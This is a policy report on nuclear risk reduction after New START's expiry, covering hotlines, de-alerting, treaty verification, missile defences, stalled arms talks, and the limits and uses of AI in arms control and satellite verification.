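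A telephone call alone cannot show that a warning of attack is false, because a government that had launched an attack would also deny it. If attackers and innocent governments are equally likely to deny an attack, the denial is not evidence either way. A call is more useful if it gives details the other side can check, such as the course of a stray missile, or if the caller also does something an attacker would avoid, such as ordering bombers back to base.

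Advance notice of a rocket's launch site and date lets officers compare what they see with what they expect. An attacker could disguise one missile as an announced launch, but not hundreds. The notice also has to reach the radar crews, which it failed to do before the Norwegian launch of 1995. Governments could test this cheaply by sending practice notices and asking the crews whether they had received them.

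Sharing data from warning sensors would go further. Russia and the United States agreed in 2000 to open a joint centre in Moscow to do this, but never did. Each would have had to trust that the other was not sending false data, and to reveal something about what its own sensors could detect. A modern centre would also need to keep the two countries' data separate. If one program merged the data before anyone examined them, an error in the program could mislead both governments at once.

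Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable mentioned CATALINK, a newer proposal for a multinational hotline that would keep working when ordinary communications fail. It would help leaders explain themselves after a cyberattack or the loss of satellites, when doing so is most necessary and most difficult.

### Lower alert levels

States disagree about which launch preparations to undo. Opatowski found that the five nuclear-weapon states most often mention de-targeting (removing target coordinates from missiles), while states without nuclear weapons more often ask for de-alerting (making missiles take longer to launch). Russia and the United States agreed in 1994 to de-target their missiles, but crews can restore the coordinates within minutes, and outsiders cannot check whether they have. De-targeting might stop an accidental launch from hitting a city, but it gives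 leaders no extra time to decide.

Storing warheads apart from missiles would add hours or days to the time needed to launch them, and satellites might detect crews reattaching the warheads. The American bomber force has worked this way since the early 1990s, when the air force took its bombers off alert and put their weapons in storage. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that crews could load hundreds of these weapons within days or weeks, but warns that weapons on bombers would be more exposed to accidents and terrorists. The arrangement has lasted partly because submarines can retaliate while the bombers are unarmed.

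Opponents of de-alerting worry that states would race to reverse it in a crisis. If one side needs 12 hours to put its warheads back on its missiles and the other needs 24, the faster side has 12 hours in which only its missiles are ready. Equal preparation times would help, as would leaving some submarines on alert. A state without secure submarines has good reason to refuse de-alerting, which is the main obstacle for Russia. China long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, but now lists rapid response among the capabilities of its nuclear force, so practice is moving away from de-alerting.

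A state could give up launch on warning by changing its plans but not its hardware, so a rival could not verify the change. Like a fail-safe review, it would still help, because a false alarm could no longer lead that state to retaliate by mistake. The United States could take this step more safely than Russia, since more of its force would survive an attack.

### What New START counted

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. The limit of 800 stopped either side from keeping many empty launchers that it could quickly fill. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty counted the actual warheads on each missile but only one for each bomber, even though a bomber could carry up to 20. The treaty did not limit missiles in storage or short-range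 nuclear weapons.

The United States and Russia exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, and gave each missile and bomber a unique identifier. Russia had to announce 48 hours ahead that a new solid-fuelled missile would leave the factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could follow it. Ten of the 18 annual inspections could take place at bases with deployed weapons. Inspectors there chose a missile at short notice and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design.

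Even ten inspections a year made cheating risky. If Russia had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, ten random inspections would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of those missiles, and thirty inspections over three years would have had a 96 per cent chance.

### What the expiry removed

New START had lost most of its verification before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Russia also stopped sending data and attending the commission that dealt with disputes. It promised to respect the numerical limits. American officials later judged that it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but they could not be sure without inspections.

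New START's expiry on 5 February 2026 ended its limits, its protection for monitoring satellites and the legal basis for restarting inspections. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the United States never accepted. RFE/RL reported that American officials thought the expiry reflected reality, since the United States faces more than one nuclear rival. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Russia and the United States had no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in proposing anything new.

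Both sides can now add warheads to missiles and bombers they already have. *The Aftermath* gives these estimates of how many:

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 more | About 400 more |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 more | 200–300 more |
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons | Hundreds of weapons |

Loading more warheads would take days or weeks for the bombers, many months for the American submarines and longer for the land-based missiles. The Federation of American Scientists considers a full increase highly unlikely. Even a partial increase could weaken crisis stability, because a missile with several warheads is a more tempting target. An attacker that aims two warheads at a silo now destroys one American warhead, but would destroy three if the missile inside carried three.

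### Limits on new missiles and defences

A successor to New START would have to cover weapons that the treaty's categories missed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has examined whether six new Russian systems fit those categories. The Sarmat missile and the Avangard glider could fit, because both use intercontinental rockets. The Kinzhal, a ballistic missile launched from an aircraft, and the Tsirkon, a hypersonic cruise missile, did not. PRIO's *Lamentations for the New START Treaty are immaterial* notes that the treaty did not cover the nuclear-powered Poseidon and Burevestnik either. A 2019 paper for the Carnegie Endowment predicted that Russia would probably not deploy those two while the treaty was in force, which proved right for Poseidon.

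The Carnegie Endowment published a proposal for a treaty that would cover intercontinental gliders, air-launched ballistic missiles and nuclear-powered torpedoes such as Poseidon. Poseidon may be among the easier weapons to count, because inspectors could check the launch tubes of the few submarines built to carry it. Medium-range missiles such as the Oreshnik would need separate limits. A 1987 treaty banned land-based missiles of that range but ended in 2019.

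A limit on missile defences would help preserve each side's confidence in its ability to retaliate. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty set such limits until the United States withdrew in 2002. New START mentioned the link between offence and defence in its preamble, but its only restriction on missile defences was a ban on converting launchers between offensive and defensive use. Under a new limit, inspectors could count interceptors in silos and other states could track satellites that might carry them, but neither method would reveal improvements in the software that distinguishes warheads from decoys.

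The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the United States could offer to give up the most ambitious parts of Golden Dome in return for Chinese concessions. Space-based interceptors are a sensible candidate because none is in service yet, and governments give up planned weapons more readily than existing ones. But the Trump administration has made the interceptors part of its policy, and Beijing rejects limits on its own force, which is much smaller than the American one.

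### Whether talks have resumed

The five NPT nuclear-weapon states have resumed talks but are not negotiating. In June 2026, Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) described their dialogue as stalled. Their officials then met in New York in the week of 5 October, with France as chair, to better understand each other's doctrines and forces. None of the five has published an outcome, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

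On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and did not mention negotiations on reductions (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Trump also said that he and Xi agreed that AI guardrails were a good idea. Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). This may be the most promising sign, since it could mean China is more open to talks, but Xi may have left the condition out only for brevity.

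Arms control talks are fragile because Russia and China tie them to other disputes. China declined to follow up a November 2023 meeting because of US arms transfers to Taiwan, and Russia wants better overall relations with the United States before it will negotiate. In December, the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) proposed that the five nuclear-weapon states freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they look for something better. A freeze would avoid the argument over unequal cuts, but it would hold China to its smaller arsenal.

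### Why AI is harder to count

An arms control treaty needs something its parties can count. Missiles are large and slow to build, but AI models are harder to count because engineers can copy a trained model in minutes. The same image-recognition software can also find either missing ships or mobile missile launchers, and a new version may be much better at finding them without any change that a satellite could see.

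Private companies develop most advanced AI for commercial customers, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons and kept control of them. For reasons like this, participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable doubted that the world could create an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Computer chips are physical and easier to count, but a cap on them would not help much here because a model that recognises launchers can run on a small fraction of the hardware used to train a large language model.

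Several proposals limit what states do with AI rather than how capable it is. A government could agree to keep AI out of launch functions, to stay out of other states' command networks or to avoid hunting missile submarines in a conventional war. The Federation of American Scientists recommends building such norms gradually, along with ways to report incidents. AI companies could also refuse to let customers use their models to authorize launches.

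Rules on use depend on states showing restraint in a crisis, because they keep the capability they have agreed not to use. Compliance with some of these rules can at least be observed. A navy can see whether an opponent's anti-submarine ships are staying out of an agreed area, but outsiders cannot see whether an AI model has become better at analysing sonar. A limit on the ships would therefore be more credible than one on the software, although both address the same threat to a state's ability to retaliate.

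### AI and satellites as inspectors

The Stockholm Initiative's idea of using AI and remote sensors to reduce the need for inspectors could matter a great deal while Russia, China and the United States refuse to admit each other's inspectors. A researcher at the Federation of American Scientists and Igor Morić of Princeton University have proposed "Cooperative Technical Means", in which states would use government or commercial satellites to count missile launchers and bombers. The state being observed could help by making its weapons visible, as under the 1991 START treaty, which let each side ask the other to display mobile launchers in the open.

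Satellites are better at counting launchers than warheads because images of a silo or submarine don't show how many warheads are on the missiles inside. The uncertain American estimate of Russian warheads in 2024 illustrates this limitation. A treaty that relied on satellites would probably have to limit launchers and accept less certainty about warheads.

There is little evidence on how well AI would search the images. The closest result is discouraging, since the US Air Force's experimental program for recognising missiles was far less accurate than it reported. False alarms would also be common. If software checked 1,000 sites every week and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, analysts would have to examine 520 false reports a year. That is tolerable in verification because analysts have weeks to look again or ask for an explanation, whereas a warning officer has minutes.

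Delay could also make verification less useful for targeting. If a shared system released its images a few days late, inspectors could still use them to count a state's mobile launchers, but the locations would be out of date for an attacker. The delay would not restrict a state's own satellites, but it would let a government cooperate in verification without giving a rival much new help in finding its weapons.

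### Whether risk reduction displaces disarmament

Several states, including Egypt, Iran and South Africa, have told disarmament meetings they fear risk reduction could distract from disarmament or replace it. A nuclear-weapon state that opens a hotline and publishes a safety review may present itself as responsible while building more weapons. Safer procedures could also make leaders more willing to risk a crisis. If a measure halved the chance of each crisis turning nuclear but led governments to enter three times as many crises, the overall risk would rise by half.

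The Stockholm Initiative says that managing new technologies does not directly implement Article VI, the NPT's disarmament clause, but can support it, for example through better verification. It insists that earlier disarmament commitments, including those made at the 2000 and 2010 review conferences, remain valid. Many of its members see risk reduction as something to do while nuclear weapons exist, not as a reason to keep them.

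Events at the 2026 conference partly supported the critics' view. Chatham House reports that the five nuclear-weapon states forced the removal of draft language calling on them to begin disarmament negotiations, leaving a vague call for constructive dialogue. But the draft's specific measures on AI, entanglement and command systems were also removed, so the five seem to have been avoiding commitments of every kind rather than trading disarmament for risk reduction.

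The objection also applies to some measures more than others. A hotline leaves every weapon in place, so a government can use it to defend the status quo. Removing warheads from missiles or limiting launchers reduces the force that is ready to fire, and would also be a practical step towards disarmament.
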